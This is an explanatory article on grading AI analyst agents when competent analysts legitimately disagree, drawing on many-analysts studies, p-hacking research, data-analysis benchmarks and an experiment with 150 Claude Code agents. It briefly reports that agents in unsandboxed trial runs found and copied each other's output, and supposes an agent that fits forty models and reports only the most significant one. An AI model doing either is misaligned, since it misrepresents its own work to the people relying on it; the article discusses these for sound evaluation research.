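# Evaluating AI analysts when experts reach different defensible conclusions

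## Why some analyses have no single right answer

An AI analyst is an AI agent that takes a dataset and a question, writes and runs its own analysis code, and reports a conclusion. Grading one is simple when the question has a known answer. Many questions don't, and competent people can analyse the same data and reach different conclusions without any of them making a mistake.

In *Many analysts, one dataset*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams of researchers whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between dark- and light-skinned players. Every team had the same data on 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows covered one player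 and one referee, with the number of matches they had in common and the number of red cards the player received in them. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

The question sounds precise, but anyone who tries to answer it has to settle several matters that it leaves open:

- Red cards are rare events that come in whole numbers. An analyst can fit a linear regression, a logistic regression (which models the odds of a card) or a Poisson regression (which models the count).
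- The model can hold other variables constant, known as covariates. The dataset offers position, height, weight, age, club, league and the referee's country, among others.
- There was no photograph, and so no skin-tone rating, for 467 of the players. They tended to be new, or to have just come up from a lower league. An analyst can drop them or fill in the missing ratings statistically.
- The same player appears in many rows, and so does the same referee, which means that the rows are not independent. An analyst can correct the standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) for this clustering, or build a separate baseline for each player and referee into the model.
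- The five-point rating can enter the model as a number, or the analyst can compare a dark-skinned group with a light-skinned one.

Each of these choices is a fork, a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. One complete path through the forks is a specification, and it yields one estimate. Each added fork multiplies the number of specifications, so five forks with two options each give 32, and a sixth makes it 64. Three outcome models, two treatments of the missing ratings, three of the standard errors and two of the skin-tone scale give 36 specifications without any covariates. Each optional covariate doubles the count, so six of them bring it to 2,304. Some combinations will make no sense, so the number of defensible specifications is smaller than the product, but it can still be very large. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, took a single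 brain-imaging experiment, found ten analysis steps for which the literature offered two to four options each, and counted 6,912 ways of analysing it.

Some forks matter more than others because they change the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. One analyst may want the difference in risk, P(red card | dark skin) − P(red card | light skin), which needs no covariates. Another may take the question to be about biased refereeing and want the same difference between players who are alike in position, build and age. If darker-skinned players more often play in positions that draw red cards, the two quantities differ, and each analyst can be right about their own quantity.

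The verdict is the analyst's final statement on whether the data support the hypothesis. Analysts can reach different verdicts even when their estimates are nearly the same. For example, two analysts may both find odds about 30% higher for dark-skinned players, but one may correct the standard errors more severely and conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

### Four things that defensible disagreement is not

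An analysis is defensible if competent reviewers, judging its method and not its result, accept it as an answer to the question. When two defensible analyses disagree, readers may wrongly attribute the disagreement to a more familiar cause.

The 29 teams all analyzed the same data, so sampling error does not explain why their results differed. If the same players and referees had met in a different set of matches, the counts of red cards would have been somewhat different, and the standard error describes by how much. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not settle whether to control for a player's position.

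A mistake is a choice that no competent reviewer would defend, such as comparing players' total red cards without allowing for how many matches they played. Some choices are harder to classify. The football data recorded each player's league and club only at the time of collection, while the red cards came from whole careers. Ten teams still controlled for league or club. D. Molden, a co-author on the Silberzahn paper, objected that about 150 to 200 players per league move every year, and considered the use of these covariates a major analytic mistake rather than a defensible choice. The coordinators asked the ten teams to rerun their models without the two variables, then let each team decide which version to keep. Molden's argument is strong, but people who knew the dataset well still disagreed about it. Similar disputes are likely over the borderline options in any list of defensible choices.

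Deliberate p-hacking is different from reasonable disagreement between analysts. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), who coined the term, use it for running many analyses on the same dataset and reporting only the statistically significant ones. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Choosing an analysis because of its result is indefensible, even if each choice in it is defensible on its own.

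The hardest of the four to recognise is the one Gelman and Loken (2013) describe in *The garden of forking paths*, where a researcher runs only one test but chooses it after seeing the data. In their notation, y is the data, T is the test statistic and φ is the full set of analysis choices (covariates, exclusions, codings, which comparison to make). A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes T(y; φ). One who fishes for a result computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. A researcher on the forking paths computes T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose choices depend on the data.

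Even when a researcher runs only one test, the true rate of false positives is higher than the stated 5% if different data would have led them to a different test. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme over many hypothetical repetitions of the study, and the calculation assumes the same test in every repetition. If the choice of test depends on the data, each test the researcher might have run has its own chance to come out significant.

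Gelman and Loken examine a study by Beall and Tracy, who found that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy combined the two colours, but a pattern in pink alone would have fitted their theory just as well. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar paper in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Gelman and Loken accept that nobody was searching for a significant result. Given the data, each choice would have looked to the researchers like the only sensible one. The same could happen with the football data. An analyst could tabulate the cards, see that the gap is widest among defenders, decide for good footballing reasons to study defenders, and run only one test, without any p-hacking.

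This makes it harder to check an analysis from its records. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values requires researchers to know how many analyses were run, and which. Gelman (2016) replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that this is not enough, because one also needs to know which analyses the researcher would have run on different data. A complete log of an AI analyst's code will therefore reveal fishing, but a log with a single regression does not rule out forking paths. AI analysts have one advantage over people here, because a tester can run the same agent again on altered data and see whether its choices change.

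The disagreement would remain even without all four. If the football teams had preregistered their analyses, by writing down their plans before seeing the data, neither p-hacking nor forking paths could have affected the results. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that the estimates would still have varied, because the teams would have registered different defensible plans.

### What undisclosed flexibility does to false positives

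Having many defensible options is harmless in itself. The damage comes when an analyst picks among them with an eye on the result and does not mention the others. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, gave the options the name "researcher degrees of freedom" and measured the damage by simulation. (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, later listed 34 of them, from the wording of the hypothesis to the final report.)

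The simulation used random numbers, so there was no real effect to find. The basic design had two groups of 20 observations. For each scenario, Simmons and colleagues drew 15,000 samples, ran every analysis the scenario allowed on each one, and counted the sample as a false positive if at least one analysis was significant.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
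|---|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or none | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Choose the outcome measure and add observations | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Do both of these and control for gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
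| Do all four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

A researcher who uses all four freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect that does not exist. Even at the stricter nominal threshold of 1%, more than a fifth of the samples give a false positive.

The 60.7% rate applies to a researcher who tries every analysis and reports whatever works. A researcher who had picked any one of these analyses in advance would have been wrong about 5% of the time. The simulation therefore measures the effect of choosing an analysis by its result, not how far honest analysts differ. An AI analyst that receives a finished dataset cannot collect ten more observations, but it can make most of the other choices in the simulation and try every combination with very little effort.

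To show that the problem also occurs in real experiments, Simmons and colleagues ran one and "found" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Their short report was truthful and met the journals' standards of the day. But it left out a third song, about a dozen other measures, and that the experimenters had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. It also didn't disclose that the result depended on controlling for the age of the participants' fathers, without which p was 0.33.

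As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed in 2011 that authors list all their measures and conditions, and report results with and without each covariate and exclusion. By 2018 they also firmly advocated preregistration. But researchers who analyse existing data, as AI analysts mostly do, cannot preregister before the data are collected. In that case, Simmons and colleagues ask them to show that the result holds under many other, equally valid specifications. A multiverse analysis runs all or many of the defensible specifications and reports the whole range of results.

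### How ordinary benchmarks avoid the problem

Before the agent starts, most tests of AI analysts rule out the choices that could lead to different answers. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe this process unusually openly in *InfiAgent-DABench*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write open-ended questions about 52 data files. GPT-4 then added an answer format to each question, along with constraints that fixed the method, the workflow or the statistical parameters. Human experts checked, among other things, whether the constraints were strict enough to leave only one possible answer. This process produced 257 questions that a short program can mark by exact match.

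The reason for all this was practical. In a pilot experiment, GPT-4's grades for answers to the open-ended versions agreed with those of human experts only 67% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the difficulty remains because even a better grader needs a standard to grade by.

Treating the football question in the same way could mean instructing the analyst to drop the players without photographs, average the two skin-tone ratings, fit a logistic regression with position as the only covariate, and give the odds ratio to two decimal places. That version has one right answer, but it no longer tests judgement, because whoever wrote the constraints has made every interesting decision. Hu and colleagues also took their answer key from OpenAI's own data-analysis agent, and kept an answer only if the agent gave it three times out of three. This filter would have tended to remove questions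 that still left a choice open and on which the agent's answers varied.

Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues (2025), in *DABstep*, instead chose questions with fixed answers. Their roughly 450 tasks are drawn from analysts' work at the payments company Adyen, for example "Which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023?" They describe this choice as a trade-off, since the benchmark leaves out open-ended tasks so that scoring is reliable, inexpensive and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The trade-off is reasonable because the hard tasks still require an agent to combine several data sources with the rules in a manual over many steps. An agent that fails at this should not be trusted with the football question either.

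The format remains common. The benchmark from Berkeley's EPIC Data Lab and the software company Hasura PromptQL scores agents by the fraction of its 54 queries that they answer correctly on the first attempt. There are exceptions. *DAComp* (Lei et al., 2026), for example, includes open-ended analysis and reports average scores below 40% on it.

Grading against a fixed answer cannot show whether an agent notices that the analysis requires a choice, picks a defensible option without being told which to take, or tells the reader that another option would have changed the conclusion. It also cannot show whether the agent would have chosen differently if its user had hoped for a different result. Writing an answer key for the open question would be worse. If the key were the median of the 29 teams' estimates, careful analysts would lose marks for making different defensible choices.

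### What a grader can assess without an answer key

A grader could assess each of the AI analyst's decisions by checking whether experts would defend the option it chose and whether it gave a good reason. For example, dropping the players without photographs may be fine, but less so if the analyst didn't notice that they are mostly newcomers.

Grading the process means examining the whole run, including the parts left out of the report, because p-hacking can go undetected however closely a grader inspects the reported decisions. An agent that fits forty models to the red-card data and reports the one with the smallest p-value may well have chosen a specification that every expert would accept.

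Third, graders can assess where the conclusion falls among the other defensible ones, which requires a large set of alternative results. An extreme result is not necessarily wrong, since its estimand may be unusual or its method better than the rest. But suppose an AI analyst reports from a single clean run, with a sensible argument for every choice, that dark-skinned players face nearly three times the odds of a red card. Its decisions and process would both pass, and a reader would learn only from the comparison how few other defensible analyses come near that number.

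## How far expert human analysts disagree, and why

Of the 29 teams in the football study, 20 found a statistically significant link between darker skin and red cards. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, but that range overstates how much most of them disagreed, since 15 fell between 1.21 and 1.39. The two estimates near 3 had very large margins of error, and one had a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that the data do not rule out) from 0.11 to 78.66.

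Two teams estimated the same odds ratio, 1.28, but disagreed on whether it was significant. One used logistic regression and got an interval of 1.04 to 1.57, which excludes 1, so its result was significant. The other used a linear model and got an interval of 0.77 to 2.13, which includes 1, so its result was not. A third team found that the odds of receiving a red card were only 3% higher for dark-skinned players, but its interval was narrow enough to make this result significant too.

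Some of the teams' analytic choices visibly affected their results. Silberzahn and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 teams that gave players or referees their own baselines in the model found a significant effect, compared with 4 of the 8 that instead corrected their standard errors for clustering. The teams also used 21 different sets of covariates. All of them accounted for the number of matches, but a player's position was the only other variable that more than half included.

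### Nonstandard errors

In *Nonstandard errors*, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 finance teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. They coined the title term for the variation in estimates that comes from analysts' choices rather than from sampling the data. If K analysts produce the estimates θ̂₁, θ̂₂, …, θ̂ₖ from one dataset, the nonstandard error is the spread of those K numbers, measured by their standard deviation or by the width of the middle half, which a few extreme results barely affect.

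In the football results, the spread between teams is roughly as large as the ordinary standard error. The middle half of the teams' estimates spans about 0.14 on the log odds ratio scale, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10 if the estimates follow a bell curve. The teams with the median result had a standard error of about 0.09. For someone who reads only one team's report, combining the two gives a total uncertainty of √(0.09² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.13, about one and a half times the reported standard error. This calculation assumes that all the teams were estimating the same thing, which is doubtful, as the objections below show.

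It is hard to say whether the football study is typical, because few studies report their results in a form that allows the calculation. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, looked for social-science studies in which every analyst reported an effect size and a standard error in the same units. They found three and had to leave out five others.

One of the five was a brain-imaging study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in which 70 teams analysed scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the task as nine yes/no questions, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the decision. The review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports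 that no two teams prepared the scans in the same way and that the differences affected their conclusions. Two teams can also give opposite answers when their maps of brain activity are nearly identical, because their results fall on different sides of a significance threshold.

The best-known study in sociology also left most of the disagreement unexplained. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were negative and significant, 17% were positive and significant, and 58% were not significant. Breznau and colleagues could trace very little of the variation in estimates to anything they had recorded about the researchers or their methods, and attributed about 95% of it to decisions they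 could not identify.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out, however, that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, so nearly every team had found an effect close to zero. This is fairly reassuring for anyone who wants to know how much immigration matters. But the teams' written conclusions closely followed statistical significance, so a policymaker who had commissioned only one of the reports could have received any of three answers.

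### One hundred published claims

The organisers of these studies picked their questions, and may have picked ones on which they expected analysts to differ. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) avoided this by starting from a stratified random sample of articles published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields such as economics, psychology and political science. The final set contained 100 studies. For each study, at least five analysts received the data, the original paper and one claim that the paper had supported with a statistically significant result. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

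Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to draw a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistical result that the organisers could compare with one in the paper. If the paper had several results that could be used for this comparison, the organisers specified some details of the analysis, such as which observations to exclude, and let the analysts choose the statistical approach.

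To compare results from different tests, Aczel and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d. For two groups this is the difference between their means, divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If two classes average 75 and 70 on an exam, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 10, d is 0.5. Standard formulas can convert other results, such as correlations, to d, but they rely on assumptions that do not always hold. The organisers could not convert the results of some analyses, including logistic regressions, which left 396 reanalyses to compare with an original effect size.

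| Standard of agreement with the original | Individual reanalyses that met it | Studies in which every reanalysis met it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within ±0.05 of the original d | 34% | 5% |
| Effect size within ±0.20 of the original d | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

In 34% of individual reanalyses, the effect size was within 0.05 of the original. Coincidentally, all the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion in 34% of the studies. Nearly all the reanalyses that did not reach the original conclusion found no effect or were inconclusive. Only 2% of all reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

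A tolerance of 0.05 is very strict. In an experiment with 100 people in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so two results can differ by more than 0.05 without the difference mattering. The wider band is more informative, and 43% of the reanalyses still fell outside it.

The disagreement was also uneven across claims. If every reanalyst had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five in a group would have agreed with it on about 22% of the claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any sensible analysis and that most of the disagreement is about the others. Study design accounts for part of this. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational data, where the analyst usually has more variables to choose from. Agreement was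 not higher for studies with larger samples.

The reanalysts tended to find smaller effects than the original authors. The mean d fell from 0.73 to 0.49, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues think the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. The way they selected the claims probably contributed too. Every claim had a significant result behind it, and analyses selected for significance give larger effects on average than unselected alternatives.

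The study may understate the disagreement. The reanalysts had read the original paper, which may have anchored their choices, and the sample left out studies whose data were unavailable or whose published result the organisers' partners had tried and failed to reproduce. The study may also overstate the disagreement, because scientists like to say something new and some reanalysts may have looked for a different answer. Some of the discrepancies may also come from weak reanalyses.

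### Expertise and peer ratings

The evidence mostly suggests that more expert analysts disagree with each other about as much as less expert ones do. In the football study, Silberzahn and colleagues divided the teams into two groups by their qualifications, teaching and publications in statistics. The nine more expert teams were somewhat more likely to find a significant effect (78% against 68%) and had a slightly higher median odds ratio (1.39 against 1.30), but their results varied about as much as those of the other teams. Aczel and colleagues also found no pattern by self-reported expertise, although most of their analysts rated themselves highly, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

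Expertise may matter more where the methods are more specialised. The recent study *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* links reproducibility to experience in fNIRS, which measures brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the skull. The habits analysts learn in training may also affect their choices, apart from how much training they have. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analysts study in epidemiology, the only two analysts who chose one regression model for estimating relative risks worked at the same institute.

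Ratings of the analyses explain the disagreement little better than ratings of the analysts do. The teams analyzing the football data scored each other's plans without seeing the results. Teams whose plans never received a low score had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the rest. Later, specialists in each technique checked the final analyses for seven specific problems, such as discarding too many players. Their confidence in an analysis was essentially uncorrelated with its odds ratio (r = −0.03).

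That correlation is a weak test, however. If poor analyses produce results that are too high about as often as too low, the correlation between quality and odds ratio will be near zero even if every outlier is a poor analysis. A better test is whether quality is related to a result's distance from the middle. Gould and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same data, different analysts*, where ecologists analysed two datasets, one on blue tit nestlings and one on eucalyptus seedlings. Peer ratings were unrelated to how far a result lay from the mean.

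In the football data, whether highly rated analyses agreed more closely depends on how agreement is measured. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the typical distance from the median result was no smaller among highly rated teams. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that other researchers, using the same data, found that the more confidence peers had in an analysis, the more similar its results were to others'. Both findings could be true, because the first measure is a median and so ignores the few extreme results that would dominate most other measures.

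Aczel and colleagues also had peers judge a subset of their reanalyses. Conclusions were, if anything, more robust among analyses rated medium quality than among those rated high quality. The researchers leave open whether this difference is noise or arises because more sophisticated analysts have more ways to differ. The peers read descriptions of the analyses but did not check the code, so an analysis could pass review despite a programming error.

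These results give little support to the idea that reviewers could remove most of the spread by discarding the analyses they rate lowest. Quality may still matter, though. Most of the participants were trained researchers, and the effect of competence is hard to detect in a group with few incompetent analysts.

### Prior beliefs and the ideology dispute

Analysts' prior beliefs might also influence their results. Before they saw the football data, the team leaders rated how likely it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The correlation between these ratings and the odds ratios their teams later reported was only 0.14. It was 0.43 for the leaders' ratings at the time of the final report, which Silberzahn and colleagues interpret as people changing their minds in response to their results. This is plausible, but with 29 teams the interval around the first correlation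 runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so a moderate influence of prior belief is still possible.

The immigration study seemed to show the same thing, since Breznau and colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation. Breznau, one of the study's organisers, has since changed his view. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) re-examined the researchers' answers to a question, asked before they began, about whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. They classed 31 of the 71 teams with usable answers as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration.

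Each model estimated how support for social programmes changes with immigration. The estimates averaged 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, a small gap. Adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size widened the gap to 0.085 (p = 0.008), enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. Even without adjustment, the two groups differed more clearly in the tails. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

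Borjas and Breznau attribute about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to five decisions:

- whether to merge the survey questions on different programmes into one outcome
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly net migration
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
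- whether to include the 2016 round of the survey

None of these made much difference alone, but combinations of them did. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative estimates on average, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

This also explains why the original study could have missed the effect. It tested whether the teams' views influenced their estimates while holding their specifications constant. If views affect the estimate through the specification, holding the specification constant removes that effect from the comparison, much as a study of smoking would find little harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

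The sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers but found that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded the disciplines. Some categories contained only one team. A statistical model that gives each category its own baseline fits such a team perfectly, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. Four teams with 80 estimates dropped out in this way, and their results ran against the hypothesis. When those teams are included, the effect is no longer significant. It also disappears when the analysis uses the outcome measure and weighting from an earlier paper on the same data. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that nothing in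 the comment requires them to change their conclusions.

Both sides have run multiverse analyses, with opposite results. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 models and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes their comment at length, 81 of these showed no significant effect, and the other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. The dispute over whether analysts' choices determine their results therefore depends on such choices too, including which specifications to include in the multiverse.

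The critics have the stronger argument here. The estimated effect of ideology barely shows in the raw averages, becomes large only after adjusting for discipline, and rests on nine anti-immigration teams, so it needs a good explanation of why the adjustment matters so much. Borjas and Breznau's explanation, that disciplines differ in both their methods and their politics, is fairly loose. They also acknowledge that the study was not designed to test for ideology and did not randomly assign researchers' views. Still, a non-significant result in such a small sample doesn't show that ideology has no influence. Experimenters have randomly assigned views to AI analysts in persona experiments on the same immigration data.

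Fellow participants scored each team's design without seeing its results, and Borjas and Breznau also found that ideologically moderate teams received higher scores in this peer review than teams at either extreme. They take this as a sign that ideology lowers the quality of research. But they add that the reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the null result every team had started from, even though an unusual design could be closer to the truth.

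### Whether the analysts were answering the same question

The most serious objection to the many-analysts studies is that their research questions were vague. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes a reanalysis of the football data in which sociologists identified four readings of the research question and blamed the spread in results on this lack of clarity. Some teams wanted the raw difference in red cards between dark- and light-skinned players, and most wanted to isolate bias by referees. A third group looked for the best predictors of red cards and checked whether skin tone was among them. The remaining teams were exploring, and some deliberately tried unorthodox methods because they knew that many others would use the standard ones.

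Each reading calls for different covariates. For example, six teams included the number of goals a player had scored. A player who is sent off cannot score in the rest of that match or in the next one, so the number of goals is partly a consequence of red cards. Including it may help predict red cards, but an analyst who wants to measure bias should leave it out, because controlling for a consequence of the outcome can distort the estimate.

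The sociologists then defined the question as one about bias, listed the covariates that would make sense for it, and ran all 486 combinations of covariates and codings. Every odds ratio was above 1, and the median was 1.28, close to the original teams' 1.31. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the 29 original teams, or about 0.18 without the two estimates near 3.

This is strong evidence that a clearer question would have brought the estimates closer together, but weaker evidence of how much closer, because all 486 models used the same type of regression, correction for clustering and prepared data, which real teams would also have varied. Among the ten teams that had clearly set out to measure bias, the standard deviation was 0.10. The verdicts remained as divided as before. Of the 486 estimates, 68% were statistically significant, and 69% of the 29 teams had found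 a significant effect. When an effect is near the significance threshold, small differences between specifications are enough to split the verdicts.

Analysts can also agree on a result that is wrong. The football data, for example, don't record how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. The sociologists calculated that an unmeasured factor only modestly related to both skin tone and red cards would make the effect insignificant, and none of the 486 models could adjust for it.

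In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) raised a similar objection to the immigration study. The teams had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, in areas as different as housing and pensions, so they were testing several hypotheses rather than one. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it.

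Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different quantities. A measure of how much a reader should trust a typical report should include the spread caused by different interpretations of the question, since the report's authors could have interpreted it differently. That source of variation has to be removed to learn how far competent people disagree about how to answer a precise question. None of the large studies has cleanly separated the two by giving some analysts a vague version of a question and others a precise one.

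In the study of 100 claims, analysts had the full paper and, for the effect sizes, instructions that pointed to one particular result. Most of their estimates still missed the narrow band around the original. But the organisers had deliberately phrased the claims in conceptual rather than statistical terms, and Aczel and colleagues agree that ambiguity probably contributed, though they could not test this. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* (Veronese and colleagues, 2021) found that results in PET, another type of brain imaging, could differ even on a simulated dataset that left analysts fewer choices than a real study would. Vagueness therefore explains much of the disagreement, at least for football, but probably not all of it.

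A related objection is that many of the analyses were poor. The football study recruited volunteers through an open call, and no journal referee could reject the stranger methods. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, also attribute part of the variability in such studies to pitfalls that analysts can avoid. The organisers' main reply is the evidence on peer ratings above. The football teams also received comments from about five other teams on average and could revise their analyses before submitting them. This answers the charge that bad analysis explains most of the spread, but it may still explain the two estimates near 3. A strict referee might well have rejected the one whose interval reached 78.66.

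### Human disagreement as a benchmark

The best-supported lesson for evaluating AI analysts is that a mismatch with a published result is weak evidence of a mistake. About a quarter of the human reanalysts did not reach the original conclusion even though they could consult the paper, so an evaluator who marks an agent wrong for a mismatch would have to mark them wrong too.

Matching the experts' conclusions is weak evidence of skill here, because all 100 claims in the study by Aczel and colleagues came with a significant result in their favour. An agent that ignored the data and answered "supported" every time would agree with all 100 original papers and with 74% of the reanalyses. A fair test would have to include claims that the original data failed to support.

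The spread of human analysts' results is a poor target for an AI analyst because it mixes legitimate differences of judgement with different readings of the question, coding errors and habits of training, in unknown proportions. An AI analyst that matched the spread exactly would reproduce the errors too. If results vary less when researchers rerun these studies with AI, the AI may be more careful, or it may just be making the same arbitrary choice every time.

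Comparing an AI agent with human analysts is more useful if the evaluator first sorts the human results by estimand, so that an agent reporting the raw difference in red cards is compared only with teams that did the same. Estimates and verdicts also need separate scores, because two teams analyzing the football data both reported an odds ratio of 1.28 but reached different verdicts.

Finally, a small group of experts cannot show the full range of defensible analyses. If one expert in ten would choose a certain option, a panel of five will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a panel of 29 about 5% of the time. If the experts trained together, as the two epidemiologists from one institute may have done, the panel is effectively smaller. So when an agent makes a choice that no one on the panel made, the evaluator still has to judge whether it was a good one.

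## How AI analysts' results spread on the same tasks

In experiments so far, AI analysts have neither eliminated nonstandard errors nor reproduced the human spread of results. They disagree on many of the same choices as people, never take some options that people often take, and usually produce fewer extreme results. Copies of one model could have all settled on the same specification, since they share the same training, or matched the human spread, since they learned their methods from papers that disagree with each other.

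### 150 agents and one fund

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) modelled their experiment on the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about 7 billion rows of data covering every trade and best quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. One hundred agents used the model Sonnet 4.6, and 50 used the more expensive Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone in a sealed container because agents in trial runs without containers had found and copied each other's output.

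The agents had to say whether each of six features of the market had changed over the decade. For each, they chose a measure, estimated its average yearly change and wrote up the result. The experiment, including two later rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study had taken an estimated 27 person-years.

Gao and Xiao converted all the estimates to percentages per year and measured their spread by the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half. They then checked how much of the variance each fork explained on its own. That share is R², which runs from 0 to 1. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a later account of the same experiment, report these results for the first round:

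| Feature | Median change (% per year) | IQR | Fork that explains most (R²) | IQR among agents that took the same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values (0.17) | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values (0.88) | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realized spread (what the trader posting the quote earns) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades (0.14) | 1.26 to 3.26 |
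| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollar or share volume (0.95) | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values (0.21) | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure (0.62) | 1.35 to 2.59, without a group of six agents |

Trading volume is the clearest case. Ninety agents added up the dollars that changed hands and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both groups were right, because fewer shares changed hands while share prices rose steeply. The agents were asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed, so they estimated different things, as many of the football teams did. Agents that used the same measure almost entirely agreed.

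A fork in the analysis can have a high R² and still matter little. The choice between logarithms and raw values explains 88% of the variance in results for the quoted spread, but all 150 agents found that the spread had fallen, and by nearly the same amount.

Market efficiency is messier. If a market is efficient in the sense the instructions used, prices follow a random walk and past returns do not help to predict the next one. Some agents measured this by autocorrelation, the correlation between successive returns, which is 0 for a random walk. Others used the variance ratio, which compares returns over q periods with returns over one:

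VR(q) = variance of q-period returns / (q × variance of one-period returns)

For a random walk this is 1. Agents that used autocorrelation then had to decide whether to track its signed value, which gave a median estimate of −0.6% a year, or its absolute value, which gave +1.6%.

The two numbers need not conflict, although Gao and Xiao count this as a disagreement in sign. If autocorrelation starts below zero and falls further, its signed value goes down and its absolute value goes up, and both changes mean that returns have become easier to predict. The SPY case is harder to judge because the daily values were both positive and negative. Still, an evaluator who compares only the signs of estimates will record some contradictions that do not exist.

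### The habits of each model

The two models preferred very different methods, so a researcher who chooses a model is also choosing part of the method, probably without knowing it. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose the variance ratio. For the quoted spread, 90% of the Sonnet agents fitted a trend to the raw values, while 86% of the Opus agents took logarithms first. When averaging the realized spread, most Sonnet agents weighted every trade equally, and most Opus agents gave larger trades more weight.

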